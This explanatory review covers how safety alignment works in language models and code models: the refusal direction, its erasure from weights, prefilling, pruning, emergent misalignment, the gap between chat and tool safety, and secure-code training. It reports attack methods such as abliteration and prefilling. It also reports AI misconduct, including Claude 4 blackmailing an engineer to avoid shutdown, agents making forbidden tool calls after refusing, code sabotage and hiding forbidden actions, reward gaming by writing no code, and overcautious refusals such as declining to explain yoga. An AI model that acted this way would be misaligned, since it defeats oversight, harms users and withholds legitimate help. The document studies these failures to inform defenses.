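This example uses activations with two numbers, though real ones have thousands. If the harmful average is (5, 1) and the harmless average is (2, 1), their difference r is (3, 0), so the refusal direction points along the first coordinate. Erasing that direction turns an activation of (4, 7) into (0, 7), and adding r turns (1, 7) into (4, 7). The general formula for erasing is x′ = x − r̂(r̂ · x), where r̂ is r scaled to length 1.

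The chat models refused far fewer of 100 harmful requests when the direction r was erased at every layer, and they refused harmless requests when r was added at a single layer. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

An attacker can build the erasure permanently into an open model's weights. Arditi and colleagues put the cost at under $5 for a model with 70 billion parameters, and the method needs no examples of harmful answers. After the edit, Llama 3 70B scored 79.8 on the MMLU knowledge test, down from 79.9, and 90.8 on school maths problems, down from 91.2. Such a cheap edit can't have taught the model anything about making weapons or malware, so the model must already have been able to write whatever it wrote afterwards.

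After the edit, Llama 2 7B complied with 79.9% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, but with only 22.6% when its standard safety instructions were in the prompt.

Arditi and colleagues found that base models already represent the refusal direction, so safety training doesn't seem to create it. This fits the later finding that some base models refuse harmful requests. Training may mostly strengthen the link between this direction and refusing, which would also help explain why An and colleagues needed only about 100 safety examples.

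It is less certain that one direction controls refusal in every model. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on five instruction-tuned models. Erasing the direction lowered the refusal rate in Command R 7B (from 68% to 33%), Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B, but raised it in Qwen3 14B (from 78% to 94%) and Gemma 3 27B. However, the researchers chose the layer by the size of the difference between the averages rather than by testing which candidate worked best. At those layers, only Command R's direction passed Arditi and colleagues' check that erasing it leaves responses to harmless prompts nearly unchanged. The mixed results may therefore reflect the method used to find the direction more than whether it exists.

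### The first few words of an answer

Safety training also changes some parts of an answer much more than others. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared base and aligned versions of Gemma and Llama 2 and found that much of the difference was in the first few tokens of the response.

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so changing only the first few can have a large effect. Suppose safety training cuts the probability that an answer to the password request starts with "Here is the script" from 90% to 1% and leaves the later probabilities unchanged. The model will then rarely write a password stealer when asked. But if someone starts the answer with "Here is the script", the model is as likely as before to continue with the program.

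Anyone who runs an open model can write the start of its answer, a technique called prefilling, because they control all the text the model reads. Prefilling works for the same reason that an opening line of code makes a base model less likely to continue with a refusal.

The model may still detect the harm while it writes. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), harmful and harmless answers become easier to tell apart from a model's activations as the answer gets longer. The difference is clearest when researchers interrupt the answer with the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn, and much weaker in the answer's own tokens.

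Changing the training method can also extend alignment's effect further into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares how strongly standard DPO and a staged version suppress the first 128 tokens of 200 unsafe answers. The staged version produced about three times as much total suppression and raised the average between the 20th and 100th tokens from 3.3 to 9.0. Models trained with it also resisted prefilling better. Shallow refusals therefore seem to result from the usual training methods, which developers can change.

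### Finding the weights behind harmful answers

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the weights that help a model produce a harmful answer, whereas the refusal direction and the first-token effect concern how a model avoids giving one. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and an 8-billion-parameter model has roughly 8 billion of them.

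The researchers began by disabling each chat model's refusals and collecting its answers to harmful requests from AdvBench. They then gave every weight W a score:

I(W) = W · ∂L/∂W, where L = −log p(harmful answer | request)

The derivative ∂L/∂W measures how L changes when W increases slightly. Setting W to zero changes W by −W, so L changes by about −I(W). For example, a weight of 0.5 with a derivative of −0.02 scores −0.01. Setting that weight to zero would raise L by about 0.01 and make the harmful answer slightly less likely. The weights with the most negative scores therefore contribute most to harmful answers.

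Many of these weights could also matter for ordinary tasks, so Orgad and colleagues scored the weights again on harmless Alpaca requests and spared any that ranked highly. They pruned the rest by setting them to zero.

The researchers pruned about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or some 40,000 to 80,000 weights in Llama 3.1 8B. They then attacked the pruned models, using prefilling, disabled refusals and other methods, and had a classifier score the answers from 0 (harmless or refused) to 1 (fully harmful and specific). Pruning sharply reduced the harmfulness scores of all three models in the main experiments, Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, while their scores on general tests, including two of coding, stayed largely intact. Even with its refusals disabled, a pruned model often produced nonsense instead of a harmful answer, such as a single repeated letter in response to a question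 about poisoning someone's food.

The hardest attack to stop was a prompt with 256 invented exchanges in which an assistant complied with harmful requests. Pruning lowered the attack's score against Llama from 0.43 to 0.24, but lowered its score against both Qwen models to about 0.02 or less.

Two controls make the result more convincing. Removing the same number of random weights of similar size had almost no effect. Trying to prune the weights behind trivia answers made other abilities worse in proportion, so the method can't isolate every skill.

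Disabling weights identified from malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. These weights therefore seem to support something that many kinds of harmful answers have in common. They are unlikely to store facts about keyloggers, since a model doesn't need those to produce hate speech.

Pruning did have side effects on related subjects. The pruned Llama refused 70% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2%. A code model pruned this way might similarly refuse legitimate security work, but Orgad and colleagues didn't test code models.

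### What preference training changes inside the model

Pruning was much less effective on some models that had only been pretrained. Orgad and colleagues measured how much pruning could reduce harmfulness under prefilling without lowering accuracy on trivia questions by more than 5 percentage points. For Llama 3.1 8B, the reduction was 47.5% in the base model and 92.2% in the instruction-tuned version. The weights behind harmful answers seem to be more entangled with the weights behind other abilities in the base model.

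Qwen2.5 14B showed almost no gap, with 93.5% for the base model and 96.3% for the tuned one. But this base model already gave refusals or warnings in response to 48% of the harmful prompts, and Orgad and colleagues suspect that its pretraining data included examples relevant to alignment. (The comparison isn't perfectly even, either. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers supplied the first ten tokens of each harmful answer used to score their weights.)

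The published checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, a general-purpose model, show when the separation appears. The table gives the largest reduction in harmfulness that pruning achieved while lowering trivia accuracy by no more than 10 points. For the last column, the researchers also disabled the model's refusals, so that pruning couldn't reduce harmfulness just by making the model refuse more.

| Olmo 3 7B after | Reduction under prefilling | Reduction with refusals also disabled |
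|---|---|---|
| Initial pretraining | 47.1% | not tested |
| Mid-training | 54.7% | not tested |
| Training on long texts | 77.6% | not tested |
| Instruction tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| DPO | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

After instruction tuning, pruning worked largely by making the model refuse. Its rate of refusals and warnings rose from 46% to 96%, and much of the benefit disappeared when the researchers disabled refusals. After DPO, most of the benefit remained even with refusals disabled. The same pattern holds with a limit of 5 points, which is a fairer test because these models answered fewer than half of the trivia questions correctly to begin with.

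Orgad and colleagues conclude that alignment first gives the model a way to refuse, and that further training then concentrates the ability to produce harmful answers in a small set of weights. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which they describe as instruction-tuned but without explicit safety training, resembled Olmo after instruction tuning. When its refusals were disabled, pruning reduced its harmfulness by only 39.7%.

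DPO made Olmo 3's answers slightly less safe in Latif and colleagues' tests, but in these results the internal separation became much stronger at the same stage. A model's answers can evidently become slightly less safe while its weights become easier to make safe by pruning.

It is unclear what about the DPO stage caused the change. Safety examples seem to have been only a small part of the preference data, and Orgad and colleagues say that separating the effect of DPO from that of extra training would take a more controlled experiment. Model size also mattered among the tuned Qwen2.5 models, where pruning couldn't separate harmful answers from general ability at 1.5 billion parameters but worked well at 14 and 32 billion.

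If a code model has had no preference alignment, its developers probably couldn't prune away harmful answers without also damaging its useful abilities. No one seems to have tried this on a base code model.

### Why the knowledge remains

Pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. When asked to explain the harm in a request, the pruned Llama scored 4.2 out of 5, compared with 4.6 before pruning, and Qwen2.5 14B fell from 5.0 to 3.9. (The researchers had to prefill these answers too, because the pruned models refused even to discuss the requests.)

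Pruning impaired the recognition of harm more than these scores suggest. The pruned Llama could still identify harmful requests, but it wrongly labelled 32% of harmless ones as harmful, up from 2%.

Retraining provides stronger evidence that the knowledge remains after pruning. Orgad and colleagues trained pruned models on 30 harmful requests with answers, and this largely restored their ability to produce harmful content on other requests. Thirty examples are far too few to teach a model about malware, poisons and identity theft, so most of the information must still have been there. The recovery was incomplete, and some answers had the layout of a harmful guide but no usable content.

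O'Brien and colleagues' filtered biology models resisted such retraining because they had never learned the facts. Alignment after pretraining leaves the facts in the model, and even harmless later fine-tuning can weaken the model's refusals to reveal them.

### Emergent misalignment

Training can also damage alignment well beyond refusals. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned aligned models on coding answers that contained security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment and later published the work in *Nature*. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in the code model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

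The misbehavior outside coding didn't appear when the training code was secure, or when the code was insecure but the conversation presented it as educational. The educational version also trained the model to write flawed code, but its answers implied a helpful assistant, like someone who gives a student a flawed login page to study. Without that context, the model seems to have learned to act like someone who slips the same flaw into a customer's website, whatever the conversation is about.

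Fine-tuning doesn't seem to cause the broader misalignment simply by wearing away refusals and letting the base model's behaviour return. If it did, the educational code should have had the same effect. Orgad and colleagues also found that pruning the weights behind ordinary harmful answers didn't prevent the broader misalignment in models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports.

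Pruning a different small set of weights did have an effect. The researchers identified these weights from the answers of a misaligned model, pruned them from the original model, and then fine-tuned that model on the bad advice. The pruned model still learned to give bad advice on the subject it was trained on, but misbehaved less on others. In most cases, pruning weights found using one subject also helped with another.

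Orgad and colleagues left out insecure code because earlier work on the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families had found that training on it causes emergent misalignment only in versions specialised for code. Code models may therefore be especially vulnerable to it. If the unpleasant character that misaligned models adopt comes from pretraining text, as seems plausible, a model can adopt it without ever having been aligned. A developer who tunes a base code model on carelessly chosen code shouldn't assume that the model is immune to emergent misalignment.

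### From chat to tools

Coding assistants increasingly use tools, such as a command line or a database connection. Refusing a harmful request in words does little to prevent harm if the model runs the command anyway.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, as agents in six fields, one of them computer infrastructure. Every model sometimes refused a request in words but still made the forbidden tool call. In one case, a model said it had to follow data protection rules while it queried and exported the protected data. Even when the system prompt told the models to check that each action was authorised, they refused in words but made the forbidden call 219 times, or in roughly 5% of the adversarial runs with that prompt.

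Some of these cases are less alarming than the example. The researchers scored only the model's final message for refusal, so a model that opened patient records it shouldn't have, saw what they were and declined to pass them on would count as refusing in words while breaking the rules in action.

Gupta and colleagues made a more direct comparison by putting 384 harmful requests to a model twice, once as chat questions and once with tools available. The table shows how often the model refused in chat, and how often it made an unsafe tool call for a request it had refused.

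| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool call after a chat refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Qwen and Llama refused equally often in chat, but Qwen's refusals were more than twice as likely as Llama's to fail to carry over to tool use. Command R looks safest mainly because it made tool calls for only 11% of harmful requests. All of those calls were unsafe.

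*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same kind of gap when the prompts are identical with and without tools. This helps to rule out wording as the explanation for the gap in Gupta and colleagues' study, where the prompts with tools also mentioned the tools by name.

The refusal direction accounts for part of the gap. In four of the five models, its signal was weaker when tools were available, and in all five a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. But when Gupta and colleagues restored the signal to its level in chat, only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls disappeared in four of the models. In Gemma, 90% disappeared, nearly always because the model made no call at all. The direction seems to have more effect on whether a model acts than on how safely it acts.

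System prompt instructions helped, but not reliably. A safety reminder cut Gemma's rate from 25% to 3%, but Qwen's only from 63% to 39%.

### Training that carries over

Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude 4, which sometimes took drastic action in fictional ethical dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. Such training had been enough for models used mostly for conversation, but not for agents.

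They think a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned in pretraining, treating the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continuing as an AI in such a story might. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. An aligned model may therefore behave rather like a base model in situations its alignment training didn't cover.

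Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in dilemmas much like those in the test reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained why the assistant chose to behave well, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on such dilemmas didn't improve the model's results in separate, broader audits, so it may have improved little other than the test score.

A much smaller dataset, in which the user faces the ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, worked about as well as the best of these and also improved audit results. Although the conversations involved no tools, the training carried over to situations where the model had to act. The quality of the advice was crucial. Misconduct rose to 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution.

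Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI also cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment, and the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. Listing some tools in the chat-based safety exercises made the model improve faster on the dilemmas, even though it had no use for the tools.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide more evidence that the documents a model is trained on before alignment training affect the values it learns. They trained two models on different documents about how the models should behave, then gave both the same alignment training, and the two models ended up with different values.

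These successes are still exceptions. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe further failures by leading models acting as agents, including code sabotage. These failures are consistent with the work of Kutasov and colleagues, whose first attempt also generalised badly. A developer therefore can't assume that good behaviour in one setting will carry over to another without testing for it.

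### From chat to code completion

Nobody seems to have run a test like Gupta and colleagues' on code completion, but several findings above suggest that refusals would carry over badly. Arditi and colleagues measured the refusal direction at the template tokens just before an assistant's answer, and *Any-Depth Alignment* found that the tokens opening an assistant's turn give the clearest signal of harm. A code editor's prompt normally contains no such tokens. Safety training also concentrates on the opening words of a reply, which are missing when a completion starts halfway through a function. The code above the cursor may even work like a prefilled answer.

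Researchers could test whether an aligned code model's refusals in chat carry over to code completion. They could take requests for malicious code that the model refuses in chat, rewrite each as a comment above an empty function, and count how often the model fills in the function.

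## Insecure code from ordinary prompts

Suppose a shop's programmer asks a code model for a function that finds a customer's orders by email address. Either of these lines would work:

```python
# Open to injection
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '" + email + "'")

# Safe
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = %s", (email,))
```

If a visitor types `' OR '1'='1` into the email box, the first line selects every order whose email is blank or for which 1 equals 1, which is all of them. The safe line sends the email separately from the command, so the database treats the whole input as an email address to look up.

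The programmer is honest and the request is harmless, so a refusal would only be a nuisance. An ordinary test wouldn't catch the flaw, because the safe and unsafe lines both return the right orders for a normal address. Models learn to write the unsafe pattern because it is common in the public code they are trained on.

### Why flawed code leads to more flawed code

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* tested how Codex, trained only to predict text and code, responds to bugs in its prompt. Codex attempted 158 problems, each preceded by three solved examples that were either all correct or all buggy. The buggy examples came from 30 HumanEval solutions written with subtle bugs, such as off-by-one errors.

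Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, so it was evidently able to write better code than it did. The gap grew with model size, and an instruction to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped only a little. The researchers thought it unlikely that strange input had simply confused the model, because GitHub is full of such bugs.

When asked for encryption keys and settings, Codex models often chose clearly insecure options, such as RSA keys shorter than 2,048 bits, even with no bad code in the prompt. Larger models were not reliably better or worse.

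A good next-token predictor should behave this way. Suppose careful programmers write 5% of their database queries unsafely, careless ones write 60% of theirs unsafely, and each group wrote half of the files in the training data. With no other clues, the next query is unsafe 32.5% of the time. That figure rises to 56% if the file already contains one unsafe query, because its author is probably careless, and falls to 21% if it contains one safe query instead. A larger model can detect subtler signs of carelessness, which may be why the gap grew with size.

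*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) later found an even larger drop in base models, though on a harder task, in which the unfinished function already contained a potential bug. CodeGen and InCoder models solved 41% to 55% of problems when the starting code was clean but only 0.5% to 3.1% when it contained a potential bug, fewer than they would have solved with no starting code.

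The evidence on aligned models is mixed. *SoK* (2025), a study of AI coding security, gave six assistant models, including Claude 4, GPT-4o and o3, either vulnerable code or its patched version before asking for new code. The vulnerable version increased flaws by 1.0% to 5.5%, which was not statistically significant. But the patched version didn't make the new code any safer, and the baseline rate of vulnerable code was 45%.

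*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) did find the effect in agents working in whole repositories. On 96 tasks that involved adding a new web backend beside existing ones, insecure existing backends reduced the share of correct and secure results by 3.4% on average. On 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects, the average gap between secure and insecure surrounding code was 35.4%. One likely reason for the difference from *SoK* is that an agent has to fit its code into the project. If the project's own functions copy text without checking its length, the agent may call or imitate them.

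A model can also repeat an old bug that isn't in the prompt. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to complete 546 lines that had once contained a bug in real Java projects, given the code before each line. GPT-4o reproduced the old bug exactly 27.8% of the time and the later fix 27.7% of the time. The base model Code Llama 13B reproduced the bug 7.7% of the time and the fix 10.4%. GPT-4o had probably memorised more of these well-known projects, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether alignment makes bugs more likely. But the results show that an aligned model can have memorised a bug and its fix about equally well and still not reliably produce the fix.

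Even when a request is honest, its wording can affect how secure the code is. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) reports more vulnerabilities as prompts become less clear, complete and consistent. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy, 2026) found that changing a single character in the prompt could turn a secure answer into a vulnerable one.

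### How often models write insecure code

*Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023), the first release of Meta's benchmark, tested seven models for insecure code as well as for compliance with harmful prompts. It reports that, in situations drawn from real open-source code, the models suggested vulnerable code 30% of the time on average. Models that were better at coding did so more often, in both autocomplete and instruction tests. *Astraios* (2024) similarly reports that larger instruction-tuned code models were more likely to write insecure code.

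A model doesn't become secure just by becoming better at programming. Better models may have learned bad coding habits along with good ones, as *Astraios* suggests. The measurement could also make weak models look more secure than they are, since a scanner may find nothing to flag in a broken or incomplete answer.

He, Vero and colleagues (2024) provide the best comparison of base and instruction-tuned models in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*. They gave each model 60 programming scenarios in which a particular flaw was likely and sampled 100 programs per scenario. They then checked the programs with CodeQL, a static analyser, which looks for known patterns of flaws without running the code. The last column of the table shows the effect of SafeCoder, their method for teaching security during instruction tuning.

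| Model | Type | Secure code, base | After ordinary instruction tuning | After tuning with SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | code | 55.6% | 62.9% | 92.1% |
| StarCoder-3B | code | 60.3% | 68.3% | 93.0% |
| CodeLlama-7B | code | 57.0% | 66.6% | 91.2% |
| Phi-2-2.7B | general | 67.1% | 69.9% | 90.9% |
| Llama2-7B | general | 55.8% | 59.2% | 89.2% |
| Mistral-7B | general | 55.5% | 63.1% | 89.6% |

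Ordinary instruction tuning helped every model, but only by 3 to 10 percentage points. The gain may have come from example answers that were somewhat more careful than the average file on GitHub. Asking for secure code in the prompt didn't help much either.

Tests like these choose situations where flaws are likely, so their rates don't apply to all code. Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *WildCode Revisited*, instead examined code from real ChatGPT conversations between April 2023 and May 2024. The models were versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old. The rate of flaws depended heavily on the task:

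- About 15% of C and C++ programs used at least one function that easily leads to memory errors.
- About a fifth of conversations involving hash functions contained a weak or misused cryptographic method, most often the outdated MD5.
- SQL injection was rarer, at 3.93% by the researchers' count.
- All 30 Java cases that loaded stored objects did so without security checks, and ChatGPT never mentioned the risk.

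Some of these are warnings rather than proven vulnerabilities, since a risky C function can be safe with careful checks around it. The researchers also found that users seldom asked about security, so a model that writes safe code only on request would have helped few of them.

### SafeCoder: learning from fixes

To make training data for SafeCoder, He and colleagues searched 145 million GitHub commits for security fixes. They kept a commit only if CodeQL found a flaw before the change and none after it. This left 465 examples, which they combined with an earlier collection for a total of 1,268. GPT-4 wrote an instruction for each pair of programs.

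In one pair, both programs create an RSA key, and the only difference is that the secure one asks for 2,048 bits and the insecure one for 1,024. Training on the whole program would mostly teach the model things it already knows. He and colleagues therefore applied a mask, m, which is 1 for tokens that differ between the versions and 0 for the rest:

L_sec = −Σ mₜ · log P(secure token t | instruction and earlier tokens)

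L_vul = −Σ mₜ · log(1 − P(insecure token t | instruction and earlier tokens))

Minimising L_sec makes the secure tokens more likely, and minimising L_vul makes the insecure ones less likely. The token "1024" adds 0.92 to L_vul if the model gives it a probability of 0.6, but only 0.11 if the probability is 0.1. Without the masks, 79.9% of StarCoder-1B's code was secure, compared with 92.1% with them.

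He and colleagues mixed these examples into ordinary instruction tuning, so the model kept training on other tasks. After this mixed tuning, CodeLlama-7B solved 35.9% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt, compared with 36.8% after ordinary tuning. The other models' scores fell by 1.0 to 2.7 points.

SafeCoder mostly fixes the types of flaw covered by its training data. On types of flaw missing from that data, CodeLlama-7B wrote secure code 50.4% of the time with SafeCoder and 49.3% without it, while StarCoder-1B's rate fell slightly. SafeCoder also isn't designed for base models used for autocomplete, although SVEN, an earlier method, is.

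*Secure-Instruct* (2025), a newer dataset of examples generated by language models, improves on SafeCoder's results for at least one model. It raised CodeLlama-7B's share of secure code from 47.6% as a base model to 69.8% on a test covering 44 types of flaw. Training on secure examples alone worked better than including vulnerable ones, which raised the share to only about 64%, so it is unclear how much a model gains from seeing vulnerable code.

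### ProSec: preferences from the model's own mistakes

*ProSec* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2024) started with models that had already had extensive post-training. Ordinary coding requests seldom expose flaws, so it used another language model to write requests that would, such as one for a web page that displays users' comments. A static analyser then checked the code models' answers for vulnerabilities.

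When the analyser found a flaw, the researchers told the model what was wrong and asked it to fix the code. They used the fixed and flawed versions as a preference pair. The model was often able to fix the flaw, which supports the Codex researchers' view that models can write better code than they usually do.

Training only on such pairs could make a model add security checks everywhere, even where they break the program, much as safety training can cause false refusals. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues added pairs for ordinary requests in which the normal code is labeled as better than the security fix. When they used only a tenth of these added pairs, the share of vulnerable code fell to about 6%, but the model's score for working code fell from about 43% before training to between 12% and 15%.

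With a better balance, the share of vulnerable code fell from 50.6% to 33.5% for Phi3-mini-Inst, a general model, and from 52.0% to 26.0% for CodeLlama-7B-Inst. CodeLlama-7B-Inst also improved at ordinary coding, from 24.9% to 29.0% on a multilingual version of HumanEval. Training the same two models on SafeCoder's data reduced vulnerable code less, to 44.7% and 40.3%.

Standard preference training isn't ideal for this problem because, as *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) points out, a secure program and its insecure counterpart are mostly identical, whereas a refusal and a compliant answer differ almost everywhere. The paper proposes localised preference training, which is much the same idea as SafeCoder's masks.

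### PurpCode: reinforcement learning with security checks

PurpCode's first stage teaches safety reasoning for secure coding as well as for refusals. For example, before the model writes code that loads a YAML settings file, its reasoning should include the rule to use `yaml.safe_load` instead of `yaml.load`. In the reinforcement learning stage, a static analyser checks the code's security, unit tests check whether programs work, and a language model checks for false refusals.

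The model soon learned to answer without code, since an answer with no code has no vulnerabilities. The researchers changed the reward for security tasks to 1 for secure code, 0.8 for a refusal without code and 0 for vulnerable code. Refusals still received a partial reward because some prompts were deliberate requests for flawed code. But a model whose code is secure 65% of the time would average 0.65 by trying and 0.8 by refusing. This reward alone could therefore still teach it to refuse too often, which made the separate check for false refusals important.

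*PurpCode* also compares the three methods on one general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct-1M. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

| Test | Before | SafeCoder | ProSec | PurpCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code, CyberSecEval | 64.9 | 74.4 | 75.5 | 76.6 |
| Secure code, CodeLMSec | 39.6 | 97.9 | 52.1 | 98.4 |
| Working and secure code, CWEval | 48.0 | 20.0 | 56.0 | 52.0 |
| Harmless requests answered securely, XSCode | 83.9 | 51.1 | 96.3 | 97.3 |
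| Working code, HumanEval+ | 79.9 | 48.8 | 82.3 | 82.4 |
| Working code, MBPP+ | 68.5 | 59.0 | 70.9 | 66.4 |

SafeCoder does very badly here, although it did little damage in He and colleagues' own tests. This is probably because the model here had already been instruction-tuned, a case that He and colleagues say SafeCoder doesn't address. The result is therefore a good reason not to use SafeCoder on such a model, but it isn't a fair test of SafeCoder's intended use.

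The CWEval row is the most useful for a programmer, who needs code that is both working and secure. PurpCode's large gain on CodeLMSec shrinks to 4 points on CWEval, where ProSec does slightly better. The CWEval scores are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 tasks, so 4 points may be a single task. A model can score high on a security scanner while improving much less at writing usable code.

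Two newer projects try to improve the reward. *SecureCodeRL* (2026), a small pilot, gives partial credit for each test passed and subtracts a penalty for problems that a static analyser finds. Partial credit helps because a weak model rarely passes every test and would learn almost nothing from an all-or-nothing reward. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) argues that static analysers are poorly suited to giving rewards during training and replaces them with a model trained to detect particular types of flaw. This detector may be more flexible, but the code model could learn to exploit its mistakes.

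### Does general preference alignment help?

General preference alignment doesn't seem to make code much more secure unless the training also rewards security. CodeLlama-7B-Inst was trained on answers that a reward model had selected partly for safety, and it almost stopped producing toxic text. Yet in Xu and colleagues' tests, about half of its code was vulnerable before it received security training.

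Newer models also respond safely to harmful requests more reliably than they write secure code. In *PurpCode*'s tests, with a safety reminder in the prompt, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 responded safely to more than 99% of CyberSecEval's requests for help with cyberattacks. In conversations that university red teams designed to defeat a smaller PurpCode model, the two models responded safely 96% and 92% of the time, respectively. But only 64% to 68% of their code was secure on CyberSecEval and CodeLMSec. DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models, whose developers hadn't documented any safety alignment, scored between 58% and 78%.

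These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training. No study seems to measure how often the same model writes insecure code just before and just after general RLHF or DPO. Such training might make code more secure, particularly if the judges are good programmers who happen to prefer careful code.

Most judges would probably miss the difference, though. In the order-search example, both answers are short, polite and correct for every normal customer, and a judge without security training might prefer the first because it is easier to read. The Codex researchers suggested RLHF as a possible remedy in 2021, but also proposed giving the human judges automated testing and verification tools.

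## Releasing a code model without alignment

A model can learn basic refusals from few safety examples, so the cost of training can't fully explain why developers still release code models without alignment. For some uses, alignment adds little or interferes with the work.

### Reasons for skipping alignment

Researchers need models from before alignment to find out what alignment does. Olmo 3's developers published a checkpoint from every stage of training. Without those checkpoints, Orgad and colleagues could not have seen when the model's ability to give harmful answers became separable from its other abilities.

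Developers also have commercial reasons to release a code model without alignment. A programmer who pauses halfway through a line wants the rest of the line rather than a chat reply, and instruction tuning often makes a model worse at completing it. Other companies want a base model they can train further. A bank with millions of lines of COBOL, for example, might tune the model on that code and decide which requests the model should refuse, instead of inheriting refusals designed for the general public.

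Deciding what a code model should refuse takes more work than training it to refuse. Someone has to write a policy for dual-use requests, and people who understand malware have to test the result. Meta could call on its own security experts to red-team Code Llama, but a small research group may not have anyone with that experience.

Aligned models also refuse some requests made for legitimate security work, such as Carleo and colleagues' requests for flawed programs to train a vulnerability detector. A model that didn't refuse would have suited them better, provided it was good enough at writing such programs.

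Model cards seldom explain why a code model was released without alignment. Hugging Face gives a reason for StarChat-β, which it found more helpful at coding without the refusals. IBM's card for *granite-8b-code-base-4k*, a larger Granite base model, lists uses such as writing unit tests and detecting vulnerabilities but doesn't explain why the model lacks safety alignment.

### Warnings and licences

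In the model card, IBM asks people to use the model "with ethical intentions and in a responsible way". This is only a request, because IBM released the model under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that doesn't restrict what people use the software for.

BigCode went further with StarCoder by writing a licence, OpenRAIL-M, that forbids 14 uses. The OECD's *BigCode OpenRAIL-M License Agreement* describes it as the latest of the "responsible AI licenses" as of May 2023. One forbidden use is generating or spreading malware, a ban BigCode added to the earlier licence it started from. Others include harassment, automated decisions in the justice system, and publishing the model's output without saying a machine wrote it.

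The BigCode licence grants copyright and patent permissions only to users who comply with its restrictions. Anyone who shares the model or a modified version must pass on the same restrictions or similar ones. A new model trained on StarCoder's output counts as a modified version. A company that turns StarCoder into a coding assistant must bind its customers to such restrictions through its terms of service.

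The licence can handle some dual-use cases better than a refusal can. BigCode reads "malware" as implying an intent to harm, so the licence allows someone to generate a script that encrypts a home directory to protect it during a laptop repair, but not to generate the same script for extortion. But the licence applies to what people do with the model, so it doesn't prevent the model from writing the script for an extortionist.

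BigCode also reserves the right to restrict misuse remotely, but admits that the model has no built-in mechanism for this. A company that hosts the model can revoke a customer's access key, but nobody can disable a downloaded copy. BigCode would have to discover the misuse, identify the person and take legal action. The licence seems more likely to influence companies with legal departments than extortionists, who have already accepted the risk of prison.

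*Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), a commentary on the earlier licence, questions how far its wording was meant to act against unethical uses rather than express concern about them. BigCode later substantially rewrote the clauses on use and sharing, so the criticism may not fully apply to StarCoder's version. The new wording doesn't solve the problem of detecting misuse.

### Guard models

A company can add a guard model to any language model, including a base model. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy et al., 2024) describes a family of guard models from IBM with 2 and 8 billion parameters. Each model outputs "Yes" or "No" to indicate whether a text is risky, and the probabilities of the two outputs give a confidence score.

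On tests of harmful content, Granite Guardian achieved an AUC of 0.871, compared with 0.5 for random scoring. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen harmful text a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one.

A guard with that score could still flag mostly harmless prompts if harmful ones are rare. Suppose its developers set the threshold so that it catches 80% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, which would be compatible with an AUC of 0.87. If 100 of 100,000 prompts are harmful, it flags 80 of them and 9,990 harmless prompts, so more than 99% of the prompts it blocks are harmless. A higher threshold would block fewer harmless prompts but miss more harmful ones.

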